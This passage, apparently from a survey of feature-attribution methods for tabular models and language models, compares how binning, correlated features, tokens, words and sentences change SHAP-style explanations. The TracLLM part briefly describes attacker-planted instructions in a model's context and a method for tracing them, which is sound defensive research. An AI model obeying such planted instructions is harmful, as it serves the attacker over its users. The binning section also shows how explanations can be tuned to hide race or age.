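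The baseline is also a choice. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replace every embedding with zeros, which doesn't correspond to any text the model could receive. They defend this by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Their scores look reasonable. For a model that classified questions, the scores gave credit to "how many" when the model predicted a numerical answer. They also exposed a fault, since the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. Sarpong and Commey list the path from the baseline to the input as another assumption to report, because researchers have proposed several alternatives to a straight line.

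### Binning ages and merging categories

An analyst can also make a feature's values coarser, which doesn't change the number of players. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested this on two census datasets from Virginia. One has 46,144 records and 8 features, and was used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The other has 25,524 records and 16 features, and was used to predict public health insurance coverage. The models were ensembles of decision trees trained with XGBoost.

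In one group of experiments, researchers sorted ages into bins in different ways and trained a new model on each version of the data. On the income data, age's rank among the features moved by up to 20 places for some people. The data has only 8 features, so a move that large is possible only if the ranking counts the many true-or-false columns that stand for occupations and other categories. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places.

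In the other group, they kept the trained model fixed and changed only the data used for the explanation. For one person in the income data, age had a score of 0.99 and ranked first. They divided the age range into 12 equal bins and replaced the person's age with the median age of its bin. The score dropped to 0.37, and age fell to fifth. A lender that gave only four reasons, the most that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau considers helpful, would no longer mention age.

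Someone who wants to hide the influence of age can search for the bins that hide it best. Hwang and colleagues did this with an optimisation program, requiring the scores to still add up to the model's original decision about as often as with equal bins. With the bins it found, the scores added up to the decision for at least 88% of people. Merging racial categories can also hide the influence of race. When White and Black people were put in one category in the insurance data, the importance of race fell close to zero, and the scores still matched the decision for 98% of people.

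Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeated the fixed-model test with more controls. The model was a random forest, an ensemble of independently trained decision trees, and it predicted income from 12 features in an older census dataset. Patel rounded ages to the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 bins, of either equal widths or equal numbers of people, and explained the same 120 predictions under all six schemes.

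KernelSHAP and LIME rely on random samples, so their scores change a little between runs. Patel measured this noise by repeating the explanations with nothing changed. The typical change in KernelSHAP's score for age was 2.4 to 59 times as large as the noise across the six schemes. LIME's change was larger than its noise under only two schemes, so its changes under the other four could be random variation rather than an effect of the bins.

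Patel also proves that a fixed model doesn't make this a test of the explanation method alone. Each of KernelSHAP's artificial inputs takes its age either from the person being explained or from someone else in the data, so rounding the age afterwards is the same as rounding everyone's age beforehand. If q is the rounding, B the set of other people and f the model, then

KernelSHAP(f after q, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

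Dividing ages into three bins of equal width changes the age of everyone under about 41 to 29.2. The new score for a 20-year-old is therefore the correct score for a 29-year-old in a population with rounded ages. This equivalence doesn't hold for LIME, which fits its linear model to the original ages. The drop from 0.99 to 0.37 in Hwang and colleagues should be read similarly, because the person's age in the explained record also changed. The bins there are only about six years wide, so such a large drop suggests that the model's output is very sensitive to age in that range.

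The rounding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of the 120 people. But depending on the scheme, between 45% and 94% of the 120 kept their class while KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than noise would normally explain. The feature rankings changed little, with a median correlation of at least 0.979 between the old and new orderings, where 1 means identical. The top three features were typically the same, and even the coarsest bins typically moved age by only one or two places.

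Much of the contrast arises because the two papers measured different things. The shifts of 20 places are extreme cases from retrained models, while Patel reports medians for a fixed model. In a side experiment, Patel retrained a forest on binned ages, and the scores changed about twice as much as with the model fixed. Patel also kept each category as a single column, so there were fewer features for age to fall below, and chose the bins in advance instead of searching for damaging ones. The datasets and models also differ, and Patel studied only age, so the result doesn't show that merging racial categories has a small effect.

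With an ordinary choice of bins, most people can probably rely on a list of the top three features, but not on the size of a score. Even the list can be unreliable for some people, or when a lender chose the bins to hide something.

### Rankings of correlated features

Retraining can upset a ranking even when the features stay exactly the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all of these properties:

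- It is faithful, so that a feature with a higher score in a model ranks above one with a lower score.
- It is stable, so that the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete, meaning here that it puts every pair of features in order.

The theorem concerns global explanations, such as the average size of each feature's SHAP scores. It assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, each scores higher than the other in some training runs. To prove the theorem, suppose income scores higher than the debt-to-income ratio in one model and lower in another. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models.

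If two columns are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure doesn't favor either one, each will rank above the other half of the time. Real columns are rarely interchangeable, and if one carries clearly more information, most training runs will rank it higher. Still, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

The gap between the scores of two correlated columns also depends on the type of model. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so if the first tree happens to use one column, it leaves less for the other to explain. In an idealised version, the ratio between their scores is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. This is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9, although the measured ratio in the simplest trees was only about 2. The trees of a random forest don't depend on each other, so the gap shrinks as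 the number of trees grows.

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models with different random seeds and averaging their scores, which reduced reversals to below 1%. Interchangeable features then tie, so the ranking is stable but no longer orders every pair of features. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but only one model scored the borrower's application. Under American credit rules, the lender must disclose the factors that this model scored. A lender could instead merge income and the ratio into one player and explain the model in use. The merged score would probably vary less between training runs than the separate scores, but the borrower would not learn how much of it was due to income.

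## Why are tokens poor features for a language model?

A language model receives every prompt as a list of tokens, so an attribution method can use the tokens directly as features. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) adapts Shapley values to prompts in this way. Tokens have one of the four properties of a useful feature, which is that the model responds to them. But many tokens mean nothing to a person, few can be removed without making the text abnormal, and the same token can mean different things in different prompts.

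### Pieces of words

Tokenizers split text according to statistics rather than meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2 models splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". "Hawaii" becomes two tokens, while "hawaii" becomes four. SHAP divides each interaction equally among the tokens involved, so the total credit for the word may depend on whether it is capitalized.

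After a few layers, the model often has a representation of the whole word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took Llama 2 7B's activations at the last token of words such as "unhappiness", which may be split into the tokens "un", "h" and "appiness". They inserted these activations into a new prompt in place of a word and asked the model to repeat the word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, although the new prompt didn't contain the earlier tokens. For about 23% of the words, activations from any layer failed to produce the full word.

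*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) identifies which parts of the network do this. Busigin and Pinter took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, split each in two, and checked whether the activations near the end of the network resembled those for the intact word. The model recovered "poor" from "po" and "or", but did much worse at recovering "error" from "err" and "or". Both words end in the same token, so the difference must come from the first one. They then copied the output of an early attention layer from the successful run into the failed one. Over more than 6,000 such pairs of words, this moved the late activations 53% of the way towards those for the successful word.

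In pairs that share the first token, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the output of the MLP in the same layer closed 53% of the gap. So attention brings information about the earlier token to the last one, and the MLP combines the two. The same two steps occurred in all twelve models tested, spread over one to ten layers.

When the recovery fails, the model's output changes. If "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", as it does for the intact word. If the split is "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it processes the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Among the fifth of splits that the model recovered best, its top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the fifth it recovered worst.

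When recovery succeeds, the later layers work with something close to a word, so separate scores for "ad" and "vanced" divide a unit the model has already put together. When it fails, the "d" in "advance d" acts as a separate unit, and a score for the whole word would hide that failure. Busigin and Pinter could study only words that also exist as single tokens, so for rare words and names, which tokenizers usually split, the best evidence is still the 64% and 23% from Kaplan and colleagues.

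### Neighbours and positions

The effect of a whole word also depends heavily on its neighbours. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where the praise comes from "never" and "fails" together. Masking "never" turns a positive rating into a negative one. SHAP and similar methods give both words positive scores, which would mislead anyone who took the score of "fails" as the effect of that word alone.

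A position in a prompt has no fixed meaning, unlike a table column such as "income". The fortieth token may be "the" in one prompt and "Atlanta" in another, so an average over position 40 has no clear meaning. Adding a space or a line break near the start also shifts every later token. This kind of padding disturbs models more than any other type of edit in the catalogue of *perturber* (2026), a service that makes small changes to prompts without changing their meaning.

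Averaging a token's attributions over all its occurrences, as Ribeiro and colleagues in effect did with "Posting", mixes different uses of the token. Many words, like "bank", have several meanings, and a token such as "ort" can belong to hundreds of unrelated words. The average may also partly reflect the attribution method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared six methods on two text classifiers and found that some favour particular words or positions.

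### Text with missing tokens

To score a token, SHAP has to run the model without it. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) explains that these incomplete inputs often differ from the model's training data and can distort the scores. The impossible borrowers in the loan table pose the same problem.

The size of the distortion depends on the substitute. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared several substitutes by measuring how accurate text classifiers remained when tokens were missing. On a sentiment task, replacing embeddings with zeros reduced one model's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using a mask token, which stands for a hidden word. Sundararajan and colleagues chose zeros as their baseline for text. The 2021 paper's main recommendation is to train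 the model on incomplete texts as well, but an analyst explaining someone else's language model can't do that.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask marker for language models and argues that this removes a word's meaning without making the input abnormal. This seems doubtful, because most models that generate text have not seen the marker often. The classifiers in the 2021 comparison had seen it many times while learning to fill in masked words, before they were trained to classify.

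Another approach is to let a second language model fill the gap with a plausible word, but this can hide the original word's effect completely. *Double Trouble* (2021) illustrates this with a sentence about people preparing hot air balloons. When "hot" is removed, the second model puts it back, so the input doesn't change and the word scores near zero. The score stayed near zero even when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so it contained no information about the classifier.

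### Sampling instead of counting

A prompt much longer than a sentence has too many subsets of tokens for exact Shapley values, so TokenSHAP runs the model on a sample of them, which always includes every subset that leaves out just one token. It then measures how closely the words of each answer match those of the answer to the full prompt. A token's score is the average similarity for subsets that contain the token minus the average for subsets that don't.

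This gives every subset the same weight regardless of size, so it is slightly different from the Shapley formula. Over all subsets, the difference between the two averages is the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory. If three players produce 6 only when all are present, the Shapley value gives each of them 2, while the Banzhaf value gives each 1.5, which adds up to 4.5. TokenSHAP then rescales the scores.

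Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the method by inserting random words into prompts. On average, the method scored the original words 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.017 for random scores and 0.019 when another language model rated the words. The test assumes that random words have little influence on the model, which may be wrong, so it measures whether the scores look sensible more than whether they are correct.

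Language models usually choose their words at random, so the same subset can also produce a different answer each time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that the scores may then not add up to the total. Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it solves this, but the number of subsets still grows exponentially with the number of players. Another option in the paper needs less computation because it calculates Shapley values within a short window that moves along the prompt, but it can give different scores to two players with identical effects.

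### Mohammadi's audit

The most detailed test of small text units is in Mohammadi's working paper *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), whose current version uses models from 2026. It concerns market researchers who ask language models to stand in for customers. A typical prompt offers a choice between Flight A, which costs $200 and takes five hours, and Flight B, which costs $350 and takes two hours, and asks for a single letter in reply. Mohammadi reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from the model and divides up the log-odds, log(p(A)/p(B)), so randomness in the answers doesn't affect the results.

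The audit covers four models with public weights: Muse Glimmer from Meta, Qwen 3.8 27B, and the 12B and 31B versions of Google's Gemma 4. Each answered 16 versions of a question about flights, 16 about hotels and 16 about smartphones.

Changes that no customer would notice could alter the answer. Mohammadi inserted four zero-width spaces (invisible characters that mark where a line may break) after the flight question. Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531, and adding a fifth space lowered it to 0.500. Five blank lines lowered the same probability in Gemma 4 12B from 0.915 to 0.593.

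Mohammadi's first game, the edit game, divides credit among changes to a complete prompt. For flights, the players are a $150 change in the price of Flight A and ten harmless edits, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon. Eleven players have 2,048 combinations, few enough to run them all. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change in half of the 16 flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit than the edits in three quarters of the questions.

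The effect of an edit depended on which other edits had already been made. Putting both flights on one line moved Muse Glimmer's log-odds by +0.38 when it was the only edit and by −0.38 when it was made last of the ten. Its Shapley value among the ten edits was −0.08, which looks like no effect. Mohammadi therefore reports all three numbers for every player.

The same thing happened with a familiar sales technique, putting "only" before a price. Writing "costs only $200" in the original question made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight. Mohammadi also added "only" to each of the 1,024 versions that the ten edits can produce. It raised the probability of that choice in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248, so an experiment with a single wording could have found any of these results.

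The second game, the word game, divides credit among the parts of one prompt. The flight question has 49 parts, mostly single words, with each price or travel time counted as one part together with its unit. An underscore replaces an absent word. Mohammadi estimated the scores from 1,000 random orderings, which takes about 50,000 model runs per question. Tokens would also work, but Mohammadi chose words because a researcher can change them and because every model receives the same words, while each has its own tokenizer.

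Mohammadi summarises the result with the attribute share, which is the fraction of all credit, ignoring signs, that goes to the prices and travel times. For Muse Glimmer's answer to the original question, the share was 11.2%, and the highest-scoring part was the "B." at the end of the instruction to answer with a letter. Across the 16 flight questions, the median share ranged from 8.6% for Muse Glimmer to 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B. The median stayed below half in every word game, for all four models and all three products.

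Even when the share was low, the models took the flights into account. When one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, all four models chose it every time, with a probability above 0.9. Removing any one of the four values from Muse Glimmer's original prompt moved the log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31, but the Shapley values for those four were only 0.03 to 0.37 in size. They are smaller because most of the subsets used to compute a Shapley value are texts full of underscores, where "$200" means little on its own.

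A part of the prompt can also change the answer while receiving little credit. Adding "You are a consumer" before the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, but that sentence received only about 1% of the credit.

The substitute for absent words made little difference. For Qwen, the median share on flights was 19.1% with underscores. It stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% when Mohammadi used an empty string or random tokens instead, or measured the answer on another scale. The grouping of words made a much larger difference:

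| Players in the flight question | Number | Median attribute share, Qwen | Share if all players had equal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word separate | 49 | 19.1% | 8.2% |
| Phrases, such as "costs $200" | 10 | 40.8% | 40% |
| The four values, and everything else as one player | 5 | 64.7% | 80% |

The last column shows how much of the rise comes from how the players are counted. The prices and times get more than twice an equal share with 49 players, but less than an equal share with five. Someone could use the same model and prompts to report that the product attributes account for either a fifth or two thirds of the answer. Mohammadi concludes that anyone who reports a share should also state which players they used.

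The edit game is better evidence that these models depend on wording, because a researcher could have written every prompt in it. The word game compares the question with underscores, so part of the credit goes to the words that make it a question. Mohammadi could average over 16 prompts only because they share a template, unlike ordinary prompts, so each slot has the same role in every prompt, like a column in a table.

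### Keeping small units and adding interactions

Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, instead keeps small units but also scores combinations of them, so "never fails" can get its own score. Earlier methods for scoring interactions check every possible combination up to some size, which limits them to about 20 inputs, while SPEX handles about 1,000.

SPEX writes the model's output for any subset S of the words as a sum over all possible combinations T:

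f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

Each combination of words T has a fixed coefficient F(T). The formula adds the coefficient if an even number of the words in T are present and subtracts it if the number is odd. This is a Fourier transform for functions of on-off switches. Suppose the review "not bad" is rated 0 with neither word present, −1 with only "not", −3 with only "bad" and +2 with both. The coefficients are then −0.5 for the empty combination, −1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1.5 for the pair, which is the largest.

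A prompt of 1,000 words has 2^1000 coefficients. Kang and colleagues rely on nearly all of them being close to zero, which they call sparsity, and on the large ones usually involving fewer than five words. This lets SPEX find the large coefficients in two steps.

1. It runs the model on 256 subsets of the words, chosen so that the outputs reveal 256 sums, each of which mixes many coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain just one that matters.
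2. It repeats the runs with certain words switched, so that present words become absent and absent ones present. A coefficient changes sign if its combination contains an odd number of the switched words. The pattern of sign changes over many repetitions therefore identifies the combination.

SPEX uses an error-correcting code to choose which sets of words to switch. Such codes let a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal, so SPEX can still identify the combination when small effects from other words disturb some of the signs. It runs the procedure three times with different subsets.

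Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness by hiding random words and checking how well the explanation predicts the model's output. They use R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. For "not bad", SHAP's additive model was 3 points too high for each word alone, so its R² over the four subsets is −0.38. The best additive model reaches 0.31, and adding the interaction raises this to 1. On long inputs, SPEX improved faithfulness by up to 20% over methods that score words separately.

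One example also tests whether the interactions help to predict the effect of editing a prompt. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered wrongly 92% of the time when given a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people, so nobody needs to pull the lever. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", but *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" hardly helped. SPEX found an interaction between both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the errors almost disappeared. This is only one prompt, but few attribution papers check their scores by rewriting the text in normal language.

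SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs, which takes too much compute for large models. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using a third regularity. If a combination of three words matters, the pairs inside it usually matter too. In the paper's tests, removing one word from an important combination left another important combination more than 80% of the time. Ensembles of decision trees learn this kind of structure well, because a tree splits on one word and then, depending on the result, on another. ProxySPEX therefore trains such an ensemble to predict the language model's outputs on masked prompts and extracts the interactions from the trees.

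Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful than the best additive model. SHAP's R² at this size was below 0, which is worse than always predicting the mean. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) have since reported lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets with a related method, ProxySHAP. ProxySHAP can also correct for the difference between its trees and the real model, but the correction gets noisier as the number of players and the size of the interactions grow. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 players, so on a long prompt the scores usually describe the trees rather than the real model.

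These methods largely solve the problem of neighbours within a single prompt, but other problems remain. The faithfulness tests hide about half the words at random, so a high R² means that an explanation predicts the model's behaviour on badly damaged text. ProxySPEX needed about 200 coefficients to stay faithful, more than most people could take in, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions by hand is slow. The experiments mostly used words, sentences or image patches rather than tokens, so the researchers still had to choose the units.

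### Agreement between models on words and sentences

If a unit of text has a clear role, we might expect different models to agree on how much it matters. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested this with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, which answered yes/no questions about short passages. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far each model's log-odds moved, then did the same with a sample of 10,000 single words.

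The researchers measured agreement with r², which is 1 if one model's scores perfectly predict another's along a straight line. The median over all pairs of models was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for words. Agreement on the answers was about 0.72, so two models could give similar answers but differ greatly on which words mattered. Randomly shuffling the scores gave 0.175. That figure seems to be for sentences and could differ for words, but it suggests that agreement on single words was close to chance.

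The researchers could also compare how activations moved in the open models. When they deleted a word, the distance the activations moved was still moderately correlated across models (r² = 0.538), but the amount of movement towards "yes" or "no" was barely correlated (r² = 0.019, down from 0.201 for sentences).

The study only partly supports the conclusion that sentences are better features than words. The models may really use individual words differently, in which case the word scores are correct but don't carry over from one model to another. Deleting a word also tends to leave a broken sentence, and models may react to that in different ways. The result matters most to people who study an open model to learn about a closed one. For them, word scores are nearly useless, and sentence scores are only moderately good. Comparing token scores would be even harder, because models with different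 tokenizers split the same text into different features.

### The case for tokens

*perturber* points out that a model operates on tokens rather than on characters or meaning, so an edit that people don't notice can change the token sequence even when it leaves the meaning alone. An analyst who wants to know why four invisible characters changed Muse Glimmer's answer needs a feature set that includes them. Mohammadi's word game doesn't treat spaces as players and measures their effects through separate edits. The strings "ad vanced" and "advance d" are the same word, and only the tokens show why the model continues them differently.

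Using tokens also means the analyst doesn't have to decide how to divide the text. The tokenizer was fixed before anyone asked for an explanation, so two auditors of the same model and prompt start from the same players, and neither can choose a division that hides an inconvenient word. Hwang and colleagues showed how much someone can hide by choosing the bins for age. The tokenizer's division isn't neutral, as the two spellings of "Hawaii" show, but nobody chose it to influence the explanation.

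Adding up token scores from Integrated Gradients, or running SHAP again with larger players, also gives scores for larger units, but dividing a sentence's score among its tokens requires new runs of the model.

These are good reasons to use tokens for finding faults in a prompt or a tokenizer, but they are weaker when explaining a choice between two flights, because the reader wants to know about prices and travel times. Whole words are easier to read than tokens, but Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CafGa* that scoring every word of a long text is very inefficient and still misses meaning that spans several words.

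## Do larger pieces of text, or named concepts, work better?

A page of 650 tokens contains perhaps 30 sentences, so an analyst who scores sentences has 30 players instead of 650. Sentences are also easier to read than tokens, and a page usually still reads normally when one is missing. But a sentence's score doesn't show which part of it mattered. Several methods therefore start with large pieces and divide only some of them. Others score concepts, such as an applicant's gender, instead of pieces of text.

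### From large pieces to small ones

PartitionSHAP, part of Lundberg's SHAP software, arranges a text in a tree by splitting it into two spans, then splitting each span in two until only single tokens remain. It computes Owen values, treating the spans as nested groups. While it divides the first half's score, the second half is either completely present or completely absent, which rules out most subsets. With a balanced tree, a 512-token text needs only 174,764 of its 2^512 subsets.

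That is still too many for a large language model, so in practice the analyst limits the number of runs. This leaves some spans undivided, and every token in such a span gets the same score. The scores also depend on the tree, because Owen values always depend on how the features are grouped. The software's default tree for text follows simple punctuation and spacing rules, which may put words whose meanings combine, such as "never" and "fails", on different branches.

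*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses grammar to divide the text. Its method, MExGen, explains a summary or an answer that a model produced from a long document. MExGen scores the sentences first. If a sentence's score is above a threshold and among the highest few, MExGen splits it into phrases or words, then scores the resulting mix of sentences and smaller pieces. In one example, the model uses a short biography of Beyoncé to answer where she was born. MExGen keeps the sentence about her professions whole, while it splits the next one into "Born", "and", "raised", "in Houston" and a remainder.

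MExGen gives each shortened document a number, which is either the probability of the original answer or the similarity between the new answer and the original. The analyst can turn these numbers into scores by removing each piece once, with a version of SHAP that removes only neighbouring pieces, or with C-LIME, a version of LIME that removes only a few pieces at a time.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring pieces, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. All versions of MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On questions about short passages, with Llama 3 8B, the area under the curve was 56.4 for the C-LIME version of MExGen and 38.5 for PartitionSHAP.

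The choice of pieces may explain only part of this advantage. In the one setting where the comparison was possible, ordinary LIME with the same pieces and number of runs did clearly worse than C-LIME. MExGen's scoring methods all remove only a few pieces at a time, much as the deletion test does, while PartitionSHAP also removes whole halves of the document.

In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of summaries, shown as highlighted text. They preferred C-LIME to the local version of SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally in the deletion test. They also preferred scores based on text similarity to scores based on probabilities, by 64% to 31%. So people's preferences depend partly on something the deletion test doesn't measure.

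Starting with large pieces can also hide phrases that affect the model's output. If a model rates a review, the sentence "The food was superb but the service was dreadful" may score close to zero because its two halves cancel out. MExGen would then never split it into smaller pieces. Boyle and colleagues make the related criticism that the method can miss important phrases in passages that don't get the highest scores.

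Attribution is also harder when passages repeat the same information. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that correctly gives the release date of a television series. One passage in its context reports the date, and another contains an attacker's instruction to output the same date. Removing either passage alone changes little because the other is enough to produce the answer. By contrast, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" are both needed to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie.

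TracLLM finds such passages in long contexts. It divides the context into groups of passages, keeps the groups with the highest scores, halves them and repeats this until each group is a single passage. When a passage affects the output only in combination with another, most of the subsets used to compute its Shapley value may lack that other passage, so TracLLM averages only the largest contributions, for instance the top 20%. In one test it found 89% of the passages that an attacker had planted. These averages no longer add up to the model's output, so TracLLM identifies passages that may be responsible for the output without dividing credit among them.

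### Pieces chosen by the user or the task

Boyle and colleagues built CafGa to let the user choose the pieces. The user starts with words, sentences or paragraphs and can mark any phrase as a separate player. KernelSHAP then computes the scores. For every shortened prompt, the model answers ten times, and CafGa counts how often the answer meets a condition the user sets, such as containing "no".

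In one example, GPT-4o mini correctly decides not to recommend a restaurant to a customer who dislikes raw meat. When each sentence is a player, the two highest-scoring sentences contain the relevant facts, but the scores don't show whether the model used the fact that steak tartare is the only dish. When the user separates out the phrases that state this fact, those phrases receive high scores. CafGa's faithfulness score, which is calculated by deleting and restoring pieces of the text, rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

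Ten people used the tool to make explanations. Four experts then chose the most helpful explanation from sets containing one of these, one from MExGen and one from PartitionSHAP. They chose the hand-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. These figures are rough, because there were only four judges, and they measure helpfulness rather than faithfulness. People probably isolate the phrases they already consider important, and a judge with the same expectations will find the explanation sensible. Boyle and colleagues show users the results of the deletion tests partly to counter this bias.

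Drawing the pieces by hand also takes time and some skill. The novices among the ten rated the tool's ease of use 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, while people with machine-learning experience rated it 5.0. Both groups found the tool helpful for understanding the model.

FeatureSHAP automates the choice of features for programming tasks. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different splitter for each task. For code generation, GPT-4.1 mini divides the instructions into requirements, and the software checks that the pieces together reproduce the original text exactly. For code summarisation, a parser splits the function into its declaration and each of its main statements. FeatureSHAP then removes pieces and compares the new output with the original, using one similarity measure for code and another for prose.

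A language model used to split a prompt can divide it differently each time. Over ten runs per prompt, the most common division appeared 86% of the time on average. All ten runs agreed for at least half of the prompts, but for the least stable prompt no division appeared more than twice. The model's divisions were closer to a human annotator's than splits at full stops were. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that a different division may produce different scores.

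Their main test inserted an irrelevant piece into the prompt, such as a sentence about zebras in caves. They kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same, so a good method should give the added piece a score near zero. When a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote code, the average score of the added piece was 0.010 with FeatureSHAP, 0.054 with TokenSHAP and 0.167 with random scores. Results were similar for other models and for real requirements taken from other prompts.

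However, the test favours methods that treat the added sentence as one piece. Removing the whole sentence restores the original prompt, and the test cases were selected so that this prompt produces the same output. TokenSHAP removes one token at a time, so the model receives a damaged sentence about zebras, which may change the output. The test therefore shows that FeatureSHAP can recognise an irrelevant piece when it already has the boundaries, but not that its boundaries are right for the rest of the prompt.

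The savings are clearer. For code generation, FeatureSHAP needed about seven shortened prompts per explanation, while TokenSHAP needed about 142. With GPT-4.1 nano, this lowered the cost from about $0.015 to $0.002.

Vitale and colleagues also asked 37 people, mostly students, to rate six of the explanations. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. To rate faithfulness, participants judged whether the most highlighted parts were also the most important. They had only the prompt and the output to go on, so their ratings show that the explanations looked right to them. One participant warned that the highlighting might lead them to accept code that met only the highlighted requirements.

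### The best size varies

The most detailed comparison of sizes concerns citations rather than attribution scores. Many systems ask a language model to cite the parts of a document that support each statement in its answer. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided the same documents into chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, to cite chunks. The study shows how much text a reader needs to see for a statement to be supported, but not which chunks caused the output, because a model can cite a passage that didn't influence its answer.

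A language model judged the citations and agreed with human judges about 80% of the time. Precision is the share of cited chunks that contain something relevant, and recall measures whether all the cited chunks together support the statement. F1 combines the two. Because larger chunks contain more text, Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited about the same total number of sentences, such as two chunks of eight sentences and eight chunks of two.

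They looked at 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text. The finest available size was never the best. Chunks of four to eight sentences did best in 12 combinations, and larger ones did best in the other four. The best size also depended on the task, as these F1 scores for Llama 3.3 70B show, for statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences in total:

| Task | 2 sentences | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
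| Combining facts from several articles | 0.315 | 0.602 | 0.565 | 0.459 |
| Answering real users' questions | 0.129 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.443 |
| Summarising government reports | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.879 | 0.901 |
| Finding facts in professional documents | 0.494 | 0.795 | 0.775 | 0.821 |

Wang and colleagues explain this by how the evidence is distributed. A summary of a report draws on long continuous passages, while a question that combines facts from two articles needs a few sentences from each, so large chunks include irrelevant text.

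Some of the gain from larger chunks may come from how precision is measured. A chunk counts as correct if any of it is relevant, so a large chunk is more likely to be correct by luck. Recall doesn't have this problem, because the judge reads all the cited text together. In 15 of the 16 combinations, recall was highest at some size below the largest, which is good evidence that chunks can be too large. The penalty for small chunks is harder to measure, because much of it is lower precision, which may partly reflect this scoring rule.

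Chunk size can change which model scores higher. With two-sentence chunks, and again 16 to 31 sentences cited in total, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.536, compared with 0.398 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.393 for GPT-OSS 120B. With four-sentence chunks, both larger models scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B. A benchmark with a fixed chunk size would show only one of these rankings.

The best size also depends on how the analyst computes the scores. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces a statement in a long conversation back to the earlier messages it came from. The paper compares sentences with single words on about 60 statements from each of two datasets, using the same model throughout. One scoring method averages the model's attention, the weights that control how much information each position takes from the others. With this method, using sentences instead of single words raised F1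 for the recovered links between messages by 0.16 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. Attention often concentrates on punctuation and common words, and averaging over a whole sentence reduces their influence.

Another method, AttnTrace, repeatedly measures attention on random selections of the context. It did better with words, probably because smaller pieces let it vary the selections more finely. On one dataset, words raised the share of original sources it found by 0.28 but required far more runs of the model. The exact differences are uncertain because the samples are small and language models produced the reference answers. But the same sentences helped one method and hurt another, so a test with a single scoring method can't establish the best size.

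### Comparing deletion tests across sizes

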